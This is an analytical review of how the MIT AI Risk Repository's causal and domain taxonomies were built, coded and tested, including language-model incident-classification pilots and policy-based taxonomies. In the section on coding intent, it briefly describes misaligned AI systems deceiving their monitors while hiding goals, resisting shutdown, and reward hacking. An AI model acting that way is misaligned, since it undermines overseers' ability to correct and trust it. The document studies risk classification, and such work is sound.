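The reviewers found very little evidence for the Bolivian themes of cost and access, perhaps because most of the studies came from richer countries. "Personal factors" was too crude, so they expanded it to include age, health and past experience. At first, the two coders sometimes put the same data under different themes, so they had to write a clear definition of each theme.

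The method's main attraction is speed, because reviewers only have to interpret the evidence that doesn't fit the existing framework. *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies* (Dixon-Woods, 2011) recommended it for urgent policy questions. The method needs a suitable existing framework, and it saves little time if most of the evidence falls outside that framework.

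*"Best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) describes a second trial of the method, on programmes that help employees stop smoking. The researchers found five equally relevant models and merged them because they had no good reason to prefer one. After coding, they added some checks: they explained each difference between the starting list and the final one, looked for evidence that contradicted their findings, and tested whether the result depended on weak studies. Leaving out the three worst-reported of their 15 studies would not have removed any theme.

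### Why there are two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found two types of framework in their collection. Causal frameworks describe how, when or why a risk arises, while domain frameworks list particular hazards and harms but not their causes. A domain entry such as "hate speech" has no obvious place in a causal framework because it doesn't specify whether anyone intended the speech, and a causal category such as "deliberate act after deployment" could refer to almost any harm.

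A single scheme that recorded both aspects would be unwieldy. The Causal Taxonomy has three questions with three possible answers each, which makes 27 combinations. Crossing those with 24 subdomains would produce 648 categories, most of them empty or nearly so. Two separate taxonomies have only 33 labels, nine for the answers and 24 for the subdomains, and a user can still combine them.

Biologists also classify the same things in more than one way. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) describes how some biologists group organisms by shared characteristics and others by common ancestry. Grouping by characteristics can separate two close relatives that grouping by ancestry would put together.

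### From eight pathways to entity, intent and timing

The team started the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's grid of two stages and four causes. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and, with 116 citations, the fifth most cited document they had found. Citations are a weak reason, since by November 2025 Yampolskiy's paper had 138 but ranked only 17th in the enlarged collection.

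The grid's four causes mix two questions. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe whether someone meant the outcome, while "environment" and "independently" describe where it came from. The team therefore split "cause" in two before coding anything. One variable recorded whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system, and the other recorded intent. Three of the researchers then coded a sample of entries and found several problems:

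- "Cause" was still too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. In practice, the coders were recording who acted, so they renamed the variable "actor" and made AI and human its main options.
- "Environmental" was an option under intent, but coders always used it to mean that there was no actor. They moved it to the actor variable.
- Coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional", so they changed it to "ambiguous".

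In the next round, two researchers found that two main answers per question were enough for most clearly described risks, and they put everything else under "other". Four experts and potential users then reviewed the draft. One objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with AI tools, because a gun is not an actor even though people use guns to kill. The team changed the word to "entity". It left another suggestion, to record severity and probability, for future work.

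| Yampolskiy's cause | First version | Likely codes in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External, intentional | Human, intentional |
| By mistake | External, unintentional | Human, unintentional |
| Environment | External, environmental | Other, unintentional |
| Independently | Internal, unintentional | AI, intentional or unintentional |

The last row shows an improvement. The first version treated everything an AI system did independently as unintentional. In the final version, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system. Coders can therefore separate a machine that pretends to be benign from one that has learned to swear, whereas Yampolskiy put both in the same cell.

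The simplification also lost information. The "Other" entity category now includes cosmic rays, interactions between people and AI, and descriptions too vague to code. Anyone studying only the interactions has to read the entries and pick them out.

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which has a different purpose, simplifies the same kind of grid in another way. Its four cells cover dangers that arise on purpose or by mistake, before or after deployment. These are adequate for its subject, failures and attacks involving present-day systems, but there is no separate cell for accidents caused by the environment or for systems that change themselves.

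### From six harm areas to seven domains

The team started the Domain Taxonomy from the six harm areas of Weidinger and colleagues, whose papers were among the most cited and used categories similar to those in many other frameworks. Coders also used definitions from related papers by the same group, including *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The versions differ slightly, since the 2021 paper has a heading for leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions and the list the team took from the 2022 paper does not.

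One researcher, Alexander Saeri, did the coding in all three rounds and discussed the results with colleagues after each.

| Stage | Entries coded | Areas | Subcategories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | None | 6 | 20 | None |
| Round 1 | 100 | 7 | 24 | New area for AI capability and safety; new headings for security, competitive pressure and governance failure |
| Round 2 | 100 more | 7 | 22 | Labels widened beyond language models; autonomous weapons lost their own heading |
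| Round 3 | Remaining 577 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities separated from misalignment; short definitions written |
| Published version | Later additions | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

A seventh area was predictably needed because Weidinger and colleagues wrote about the operation of current language models and referred readers elsewhere for the safety of artificial general intelligence. The MIT collection has no such limit, so its entries about unreliable systems, or about AI with goals of its own, did not fit the first six areas.

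The split in round 3 separated misalignment, where a system acts against the intentions of its developers or users, from dangerous capabilities, which concern what a system is able to do. A system can have either problem without the other. A developer might deal with misalignment by changing the training, and with a dangerous capability by restricting who can use the system.

The published record of these changes is unusually full but not quite consistent. It describes AI welfare as an addition from round 2, but the round 1 list already includes "AI sentience and rights". It also stops at 23 subdomains and does not explain the later addition of multi-agent risks, which arise from interactions between AI systems. The team probably added that subdomain in 2025, the earliest it could have included a paper on the subject by Hammond and colleagues.

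The team finished the original taxonomy after round 3, even though that round had changed the categories. A stricter rule would have been to continue until a full round of coding required no changes. Later updates tested the categories in a similar way. They added 948 entries, over half of the present total, but only one subdomain, which suggests that the categories are fairly complete. However, coders who already have a list may be tempted to force entries into it, as Carroll and colleagues also warned.

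### Testing the categories

Few researchers who build taxonomies explain their methods this fully. Nickerson and colleagues examined 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, mostly in information systems and computer science, and found that many authors had used largely ad hoc methods. In the MIT collection, 32 of the 74 documents do not describe their method in any detail.

A good taxonomy should have categories that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development*, which builds on the work of Nickerson and colleagues, explains that categories are mutually exclusive if no object can have more than one characteristic in a dimension, and collectively exhaustive if every object must have one. Slattery and colleagues cite Nickerson's group on good practice and criticise earlier risk taxonomies for overlapping categories, incomplete coverage and the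 lack of a clear process for revision. Their own taxonomies can be judged by the same criteria.

The Causal Taxonomy passes both tests, largely because it includes the code "other". For timing, "other" covers risks that arise both before and after deployment, as well as risks with no stated time. In principle, every risk therefore has exactly one answer to each question, but the team left 136 entries uncoded because they contained too little information. Unspecified causes are also meant to be coded "other", and the paper does not explain how coders decided between "other" and no code.

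The team acknowledges that the Domain Taxonomy's categories are not mutually exclusive. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors. The two subdomains that the team separated in round 3 still overlap, because the definition of misalignment mentions systems that use dangerous capabilities and the definition of dangerous capabilities mentions misaligned systems. An entry about a model that deceives its developers to gain power fits both. Coders must choose the most relevant subdomain, so small differences in judgement can change the number of entries counted in each.

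It is harder to tell whether the domains are exhaustive. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%) and reports that the rest lacked detail or were not risks. But the taxonomy has no "other" domain, so if a coder left out a real risk because it fitted no domain, readers could not tell from the published totals.

The taxonomy is short enough to use as a checklist, unlike *AIR 2024*, which has 314 categories, and the addition of multi-agent risks shows that it can be extended. The paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website reverses the two numbers, so it is clearer to cite a subdomain by name.

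### How much the starting framework decides

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a starting framework acts as a "lens" that may distort what the original authors meant. They tried to limit this by coding each risk's exact wording. The starting framework could still affect which categories exist and how they are grouped.

A comparison of the labels suggests that the starting list shaped the broad domains more than the subdomains, where the entries led to more changes. Six of the seven domains continue one of Weidinger's areas, but only about 13 of the 24 subdomains can be traced to the starting list.

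The seventh domain has six subdomains: misalignment, dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, lack of transparency, AI welfare and multi-agent risks. These problems are quite different, and were grouped together partly because the original scheme had no heading for any of them. The team justified including AI welfare by arguing that "safety" could include protecting AI systems from people. That reading is strained, since the other subdomains concern the behaviour and limits of AI systems. A team that began with a framework for catastrophic risks might well have given misalignment its own domain and put discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together. A chart of the same entries by domain would then look different.

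Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk as observed in language models or only anticipated, and the 20 risks on the team's starting list are split evenly between the two. The team also left this useful distinction out of the Domain Taxonomy.

Slattery and colleagues took both starting frameworks from the collection they were about to code, which makes the frameworks' influence harder to measure. The collection contains three documents by Weidinger's group, and entries from those documents were bound to fit well. Carroll and colleagues had searched for their models separately from the studies they coded. The smoking review also tested whether its categories would remain without particular documents, but Slattery and colleagues did not report such a test.

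Starting from several frameworks would reduce dependence on any one of them. *Assessing the acceptability of technological health innovations in sub-Saharan Africa* took this approach by combining the frameworks its review had found with two others. The most informative check would be to have a second team code the same entries starting from a different framework. Categories that both teams produced would be less likely to reflect the choice of framework.

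### Alternatives to a borrowed framework

Nickerson and colleagues distinguish inductive taxonomies, which researchers build up from cases, from deductive ones, which they derive from theory. Best-fit synthesis combines the two approaches. A purely inductive review would group the entries by similarity, perhaps using cluster analysis, and then name the groups. It would not use headings from an existing framework, but researchers would still have to choose how to measure similarity and how many groups to make. It could also group entries that use "privacy" in different senses because they share the word.

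The categories also depend on who takes part. Weidinger and colleagues identified risks through workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers, followed by a literature review. This brought in several disciplines but only one company. Only seven documents in the MIT collection list expert consultation as their method. The collection does include a taxonomy of harms by Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) whose title describes it as collaborative and human-centred. Wider participation is most likely to help with wording and omissions, as the objection to "actor" did. It does not remove overlaps between categories, and may add some if every group wants a heading for its own concern.

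Another option is to leave each taxonomy as it is and record which categories match. IBM's AI Risk Atlas comes with software for making such links. Linking categories directly preserves each taxonomy's distinctions, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing 74 frameworks directly would involve 2,701 pairs, whereas matching each one to a common taxonomy takes 74 comparisons. The common taxonomy is less precise, because two categories that match the same subdomain need not match each other. For example, leaking a person's address and correctly guessing their religion both belong under the privacy subdomain.

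Language software, such as the sBERT model that the MIT team used for screening, could suggest matches. People would still need to check them, because software that measures only how similar two descriptions are could easily treat a cause and its effect as the same risk.

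## Classifying each risk by who causes it, whether it is intended and when it arises

The Causal Taxonomy asks about entity, intent and timing, and each entry gets exactly one answer to each question. Slattery and colleagues choose the answers by these rules:

| Question | Main answers | When coders choose "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human or AI, depending on whose decision or action causes the risk | People and AI cause it together, something else causes it, or the author leaves the cause unclear |
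| Intent | Intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal; unintentional if it is an unexpected result | The author doesn't make the intent clear, or the risk can arise either way |
| Timing | Pre-deployment or post-deployment | The risk occurs in both periods, or the author gives no time |

Yampolskiy never defined deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

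Coders record the cause that the author presents, even if they suspect that the real cause is different. The team took this rule from grounded theory, an approach in social research that builds categories from what people said or wrote. The resulting percentages describe what authors write about AI risks, not how often people or AI systems cause harm.

### Five risks, coded step by step

Slattery and colleagues illustrate the rules with short examples, but for each example they usually answer only one of the three questions. Readers have to work out the other answers from the rules.

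Fraud is the easiest risk to classify. Weidinger and colleagues list "facilitating fraud, scam, and targeted manipulation" as a risk of language models. A person decides to cheat someone, so the entity is human. The fraudster expects the victim to lose something, so the risk is intentional. The fraudster is an end user of a system that is already available, so the risk is post-deployment.

A biased model is harder to code. One of the team's examples, which they code as unintentional, reads "AI trained with incomplete data may accidentally be biased against some groups". The entity could be human, because people chose the data, or AI, because the system treats the groups unfairly. The timing is also uncertain, since training comes before deployment and most of the unfair treatment comes after it. The author's phrasing can determine both codes. The same product could be described as "developers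 train a hiring model on incomplete data", which a coder would probably classify as human and pre-deployment, or as "a hiring model rejects qualified women", which a coder would probably classify as AI and post-deployment.

Several frameworks describe a misaligned AI that behaves well while people are monitoring it and hides the goals it plans to pursue later. The entity is AI, and the risk is intentional because deceiving the monitors is an expected result of pursuing those goals. The deception may begin during testing while the serious harm comes after release, so a coder could choose either post-deployment or "Other" for timing.

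Another entry concerns the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. The team codes its timing as "Other" because both training and everyday use consume these resources. The choice of entity depends on whether the coder attributes the consumption to the models or to the companies that run them.

The entry "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" probably gets "Other" for both entity and intent because it covers two different kinds of risk. An attacker is human and acts on purpose, while distribution shift, a change in the data that a system meets after training, needs no attacker and no intent. The team codes the entry's timing as "Other" too.

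### What the totals show

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 entries with these results:

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment 13%, post-deployment 62%, other 25% |

Of the 27 possible combinations, the most common are risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment (18% of entries) and risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment (14%). The frameworks therefore most often describe people misusing deployed systems or deployed systems going wrong. Another 8% of entries are "Other" on all three questions.

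AI's small lead over humans means little. It is about 60 entries, so coders could erase it by changing about 30 entries, or 2% of the total, from AI to human. The example of the biased model shows how easily a change of wording could lead them to recode an entry. Slattery and colleagues at one point call the 42% a majority, but it is only the largest share. The gap between post-deployment and pre-deployment risks is much less sensitive to coding choices, because coders would have to move about 360 entries to close it.

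The timing figures are easy to misinterpret because they refer to when a risk occurs, which may be long after the best time to prevent it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned with safety during development may find the 13% of risks classified as pre-deployment particularly relevant. A developer who looked only at those would miss most of the entries on unfair discrimination, because coders marked just 16% of them as pre-deployment, even though developers can often reduce discrimination by checking the training data before release.

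The entity figures have a similar problem. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, but they also note that many "AI risks" require people to intervene during design or governance. For example, when a model discriminates because its developers chose poor data, the risk may be classified as AI-caused even though better training for the developers could help.

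### Where authors seem to disagree

Slattery and colleagues also compare the causal codes across the subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy. Some subdomains have a typical cause, while in others the codes are split between different causes.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% | 6% | 13% | 82% | 1% | 17% |
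| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 9% | 58% | 32% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 71% | 16% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Compromise of privacy | 26% | 60% | 14% | 13% | 55% | 32% |
| Power centralisation | 69% | 6% | 25% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Loss of human agency | 26% | 24% | 50% | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| Misalignment | 8% | 74% | 18% | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The agreement at the top of the table comes partly from how the categories are defined. The team defines fraud as using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, which almost requires a person who acts on purpose. It defines false information as something that AI systems generate or spread "inadvertently". Coders who follow those definitions will mostly attribute fraud to intentional human action and false information to unintentional action by AI. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence that authors independently agree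 about causes.

The team suggests that divided subdomains may be more contested in the literature, or more complex. For privacy, complexity seems the better explanation. The subdomain includes models that memorise and repeat personal data (an AI accident), attackers who extract private records (a deliberate human act), and Samsung employees who disclosed confidential material while using ChatGPT to help with coding (a human mistake). Even if authors agreed on the cause of each, the subdomain's row in the table could still be mixed.

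The disagreement about power centralisation looks more genuine. Most authors attribute it to people, but they divide almost evenly over whether it is intentional. A government that uses AI to suppress opponents is seeking power, but a market in which only a few companies can afford the necessary computers may concentrate power without anyone planning it. The distinction affects policy because a ban on abuses of power would do little about the cost of computers.

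Loss of human agency is the clearest example of a risk with more than one cause. People hand decisions over to AI systems, and the systems then make choices that reduce people's control. Half the entries for this risk have "Other" as the entity, which is reasonable for a risk that requires both people and AI systems to act.

Some subdomains have too few entries for percentages to mean much. The percentages for AI welfare are all multiples of one third, which suggests that they rest on only three entries. If so, coding one entry differently would change a percentage by 33 points.

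### What "intentional" means when the entity is AI

Coders marked 51% of misalignment entries and 67% of dangerous capabilities entries as both AI-caused and intentional. Almost none of the entries in these two subdomains describe a human who causes the risk intentionally, so the figures do not mean that developers set out to build harmful systems.

The goal in these entries is usually the AI system's own. If a system resists being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task, staying on is an expected result of pursuing its goal. The risk then counts as intentional, even though the system's developers did not want this behavior. The rule doesn't require the system to be conscious or to wish anyone harm.

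This use of "intentional" helps engineers, because a system with a reason to deceive its testers may behave differently once they stop watching. However, the definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. In reward hacking, for example, a system finds an unwanted way to earn a high score in training. A coder could call this risk intentional because the system was pursuing the high score, or unintentional because the method surprised the designers.

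About a quarter of all intentional risks have AI as the entity, so someone searching the database for risks caused by criminals or hostile states should select "human" as well as "intentional".

Side effects that people foresee but do not want are also hard to classify. A company that trains a large model knows that it will use a lot of electricity, so on a literal reading of the rule the resulting pollution is an "expected outcome" and therefore intentional. Coders marked only 10% of environmental entries as intentional and 67% as unintentional. Perhaps the authors presented the damage as unexpected, but it seems more likely that the coders used the everyday meaning of "intentional", which requires someone to want the result. For inequality and declining job quality, where employers may also foresee the harm, coders marked 35% of entries as intentional and 22% as unintentional. The rule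 would be clearer if it distinguished what someone wants from what they expect.

### Cases that do not fit the three questions

The entity question works poorly when several people and a system contribute to one accident. In the hospital case, a developer used poor data, a chatbot displayed the wrong dose and a nurse gave it to a child without checking. Each could have prevented the injury. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to a human or an AI simplifies such interactions. Coders can use "Other", but that code doesn't record what each participant did.

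Aviation investigators record causes in more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an incident into four levels, including organisational influences and unsafe supervision. In the hospital example, an investigator could record that managers bought the chatbot without testing it on children's doses, and that a supervisor let nurses use it unchecked. This requires far more information than a typical entry in a risk framework contains, so the system would suit reports of real accidents better than short phrases such as "overreliance on AI".

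Classifying a risk by timing is difficult when development continues after release, as it does for many developers, who release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. Suppose a chatbot develops a fault when its developer retrains it on users' conversations six months after launch. The fault arises after the original version was deployed but before the new one is. Slattery and colleagues also recognise this problem, and "Other" is probably the best available category.

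Risks from deployment inside a company are even harder to classify. For example, a developer's own engineers might use an unreleased model to write software, and the model might insert a security flaw. The team's definition of deployment seems to make this risk pre-deployment, because no outside customer has the model. But elsewhere the team describes pre-deployment risks as those that arise before a system is "fully developed and put into use", and the engineers are already using this one. Coders could defend either answer. A reader could not find the risks of internal use by filtering on timing.

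It can be unclear when an incident happened, even when the record is detailed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the problematic parts of the algorithm. It is also unclear when the incident ended, because many children went into foster care and the harm to families continued. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable.

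About half the coded entries have "Other" as the answer to at least one of the three questions. This can mean that the author described two causes or periods, or gave no clear answer. An early version of the taxonomy had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but the team merged them for simplicity. As a result, readers can't tell how many of the entries with "Other" as their timing describe risks that continue throughout a system's life, and how many don't make the timing clear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website defines "Other" even more vaguely for the entity code, as "some other reason or ambiguous", and does not mention interaction between people and AI.

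Bringing back the separate codes would be a simple improvement. Another option would be to record how certain each cause is. Paeth and colleagues explain that analysts using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy distinguish known causes from those that are only possible or likely. Analysts have applied this taxonomy to 188 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. With the same distinction, a coder could write "probably human" for the biased model instead of choosing between a confident answer and "Other".

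### How far to trust the codes

One person coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues report no figure for inter-rater reliability. They acknowledge that a second coder for each entry would have reduced the risk of bias and error, and recommend a study with coders from outside the team.

Without such a study, large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. Careful recoding is very unlikely to make pre-deployment risks more common than post-deployment ones, but it could easily reverse the order of AI and human causes, or make intentional risks outnumber unintentional ones.

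The published totals have small mismatches too. The team coded 1,480 entries, left out 136 for lack of information and discarded 87 that did not fit its definition of risk. These add up to 1,703, which is 22 fewer than the 1,725 in the database. The missing entries may have been too broad to code, which the team gives as another reason for leaving entries out. The paper also gives the human share as both 37% and 38%, and the "Other" share of entities as both 20% and 21%. It reports that 46 of the 74 documents (59%) contain pre-deployment risks, but the correct percentage is 62%. These discrepancies do not change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of one or two percentage points.

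### Eight language models and two experts

The best evidence on whether people can apply the causal codes consistently comes from incidents, not from the repository's entries. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to code reports from the AI Incident Database. The model summarises each incident, identifies the harms and assigns causal and domain codes. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to mistakes. The tool stores a short reason for every decision so that people can investigate errors. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

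The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal pilot. The researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and one more from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports independently, following the same instructions as the models, and could not use outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on each rating.

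The researchers then compared eight models' classifications with that consensus. Four of the models were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4, the last of which the tracker was using at the time. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each model classified the incidents by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, causal codes, domain and subdomain.

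For the causal, domain and subdomain codes, the researchers measured exact matches, the percentage of ratings on which two raters chose the same category. Severity and legal risk level have a natural order, so for these they also used quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The calculation squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a score below 0 means the agreement is worse than chance.

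Agreement between the two experts was only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on a common scale, and 0.56 on the EU AI Act level, which is "moderate". The researchers used this agreement as the baseline for judging the models.

| Classification | Ratings per rater | Models compared with the experts' baseline, using the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | Several models met or exceeded it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so most clearly |
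| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Models did much worse; four of the eight had negative scores |
| Causal codes | 30 | Every model exceeded it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Most were close to it; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

The researchers tried to improve the weak results on the EU AI Act by clarifying the instructions. They asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasons for their ratings, especially where they differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' baseline on all five classifications. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors on the EU AI Act were ratings that were too high and 57% were ratings that were too low, so there was no strong bias in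 either direction.

They also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see whether it repeated its answers. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five classifications, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Consistency makes a database more stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

The results are encouraging for coding thousands of incidents, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers compared each model with the experts' consensus, but their baseline was how often the two experts agreed with each other before discussion. Suppose the experts agreed on 60% of their ratings and settled every disagreement by choosing one of their two answers. On average, each expert would then match the consensus 80% of the time. A model that matched it 70% of the time would beat the 60% baseline but do worse than the average expert.

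This matters particularly for the causal codes. All eight models, including the cheaper and less consistent ones, comfortably passed the baseline. This may be because the codes are easy for models to apply, or because the experts often disagreed, which would have made the baseline low. Exact matching also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If nine of the ten incidents were post-deployment, a model that always answered "post-deployment" would score 90% on timing.

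The sample was also very small. A model that classifies eight out of ten incidents correctly could have a true success rate from about 49% to 94%, by a standard statistical estimate. The researchers treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. They also improved the EU AI Act instructions using the same ten incidents on which they reported the final result, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. They plan a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check future performance.

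The pilot also treated timing slightly differently. The researchers describe the causal codes as recording "what stage of the AI lifecycle the harm stems from", whereas coders of the repository record when a risk occurs. If biased training data leads a model to reject loan applicants, the harm stems from the pre-deployment stage but occurs after deployment. Anyone comparing the timing of published risks with that of incidents needs to know which meaning the coders used.

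The pilot's results also cannot replace a test of the repository, because an incident report describes a particular event, often in several news articles, while a repository entry may be a single phrase that covers many possible events. Two coders could agree about what happened in a car crash and still disagree about how to classify "lack of robustness". The MIT team could test the repository by having two outsiders code the same random sample of entries. With 100 entries, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether the definitions of intent and timing need rewriting.

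## Bringing laws and company policies into the same list

Laws and company policies also name AI risks, but a search for frameworks misses most of these documents because their purpose is to permit, forbid or require things rather than to classify risks. Some researchers build a new taxonomy from the wording of the rules, while others check each law or policy against an existing one.

### Building categories from the rules

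*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes policy as of mid-2024. Its eight government documents are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The 16 company documents come from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. Most are acceptable use policies, which list what customers may not do with a model.

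Zeng and colleagues read every line of each document and extracted the risks it explicitly named. They put passages on the same subject together and reworded them so that one label could cover several policies. Then they grouped the narrow labels into broader ones. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model might add risks that were not in the text.

OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for Gemma, a model that anyone can download, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession and also mentioned accounting and government services. The team listed legal, medical and financial advice as categories shared by both policies, and accounting and government services as separate categories found only in Google's. All of these belong to the broader category "advice in heavily regulated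 industries".

The finished taxonomy has four levels:

| Level 1 | Level 2 categories | Level 3 categories | Level 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The total of 314 depends heavily on the decision to count combinations as separate categories. The team paired every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy, which produced 60 categories. Pairing privacy violations with types of sensitive data produced another 72. These combinations make up 42% of the list. If a company added one more protected characteristic to its policy, the total would rise by three.

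The categories on workers' rights show how the taxonomy was built from the wording of its source documents. In the executive order, the Biden administration wrote that AI should not be used in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. Each of these four harms became a level 4 category. Together they form the level 3 category "disempowering workers", which belongs to "economic harm" at level 2 and "societal risks" at level 1. That sentence was the collection's only source for these four of the 314 categories.

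### Where the rules overlap

Companies agree on some broad subjects but much less on the details. The team grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets and found that unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data, harassment, and other unlawful activities were the four level 3 categories present in every set. Three more, including child sexual abuse content, appear in all but one set. Although every set covers harassment, no company's policy lists more than six of its 11 narrower categories.

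Some categories are much rarer. Only Stability AI's policy mentions non-consensual nudity, perhaps because the company makes image generators. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy mentions deterring people from voting. No company's policy mentions disempowering workers.

A company may prohibit an activity that its policy doesn't specifically name. Mistral, for example, had no specific prohibitions on societal risks and relied on a general ban on illegal content. The sample also excluded Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because their policies were too general to add categories, so it probably makes the industry's rules look more detailed than they were.

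Among governments, the EU and Chinese documents each cover 23 of the 45 level 3 categories. The paper gives 20 for the US order in one place and 16 in another. It also reports seven categories common to all three jurisdictions but then names ten, including automated decision-making, discrimination, privacy violations and unfair market practices. Of the three, only China's rules cover disrupting social order, only the EU's cover exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and only the US order covered harm to workers.

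Governments and companies differ most clearly on business conduct and automation. All three jurisdictions mention unfair market practices, but DeepSeek and Baidu are the only companies that do. The three jurisdictions also mention the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discuss.

Zeng and colleagues found that company policies, taken together, name more risk categories than government policies do. They suggest that governments may therefore be able to add requirements without adding to the burden on some companies. That does not follow, because a usage policy restricts a company's customers, while a law may require the company itself to test, redesign or withdraw its product.

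The policies of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu each cover more than 90% of the 20 risk categories in China's main regulation on generative AI. Neither explicitly covers the risk, listed in the regulation, of using AI in high-security services such as medical information and automated control. Instead, the companies' terms make users responsible for the risks of using their AI services, including inaccurate answers.

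### Why a prohibited use is not the same as a risk

A prohibited use is something a customer must not do, whereas a risk can lead to harm even if every customer follows the rules. A company can forbid its customers to write malware, but it can't remove misalignment or reduce its own electricity use by changing their contracts. Under the Causal Taxonomy, most prohibited uses would count as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment.

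In the hospital example, OpenAI's rule on medical advice would forbid the hospital from giving patients tailored advice from a chatbot without professional review. But the rule does not make the chatbot's answer more accurate, so if a nurse reviewed the dose and missed the error, the hospital could comply with the rule and the child would still be injured.

Companies may also forbid things that many people would not consider harmful. The Chinese policies prohibit "damaging state interests" and "undermining national unity", and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing some of these rules amounts to censorship. Listing such prohibitions simply as risks means adopting the government's view of what is dangerous. It would be better for a catalogue to record who prohibits the activity and where.

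The choice of company documents also leaves out important risks. Zeng and colleagues excluded policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which guides decisions about releasing models with dangerous capabilities. They wanted prohibitions they could compare directly with binding law. That was reasonable, but it means *AIR 2024* covers little of how companies plan to control their most capable models.

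### What has changed since 2024

Several of the source documents are now out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, so none of the documents Zeng and colleagues used is a current source for the branch on disempowering workers. The category still describes a possible harm, but it no longer reflects US policy.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after the paper appeared. Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The timetable for high-risk systems became less certain. According to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026), EU governments and the European Parliament failed to agree in late April 2026 on postponing the duties for these systems, and deferred the decision to May. The proposal would delay duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months,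 to December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

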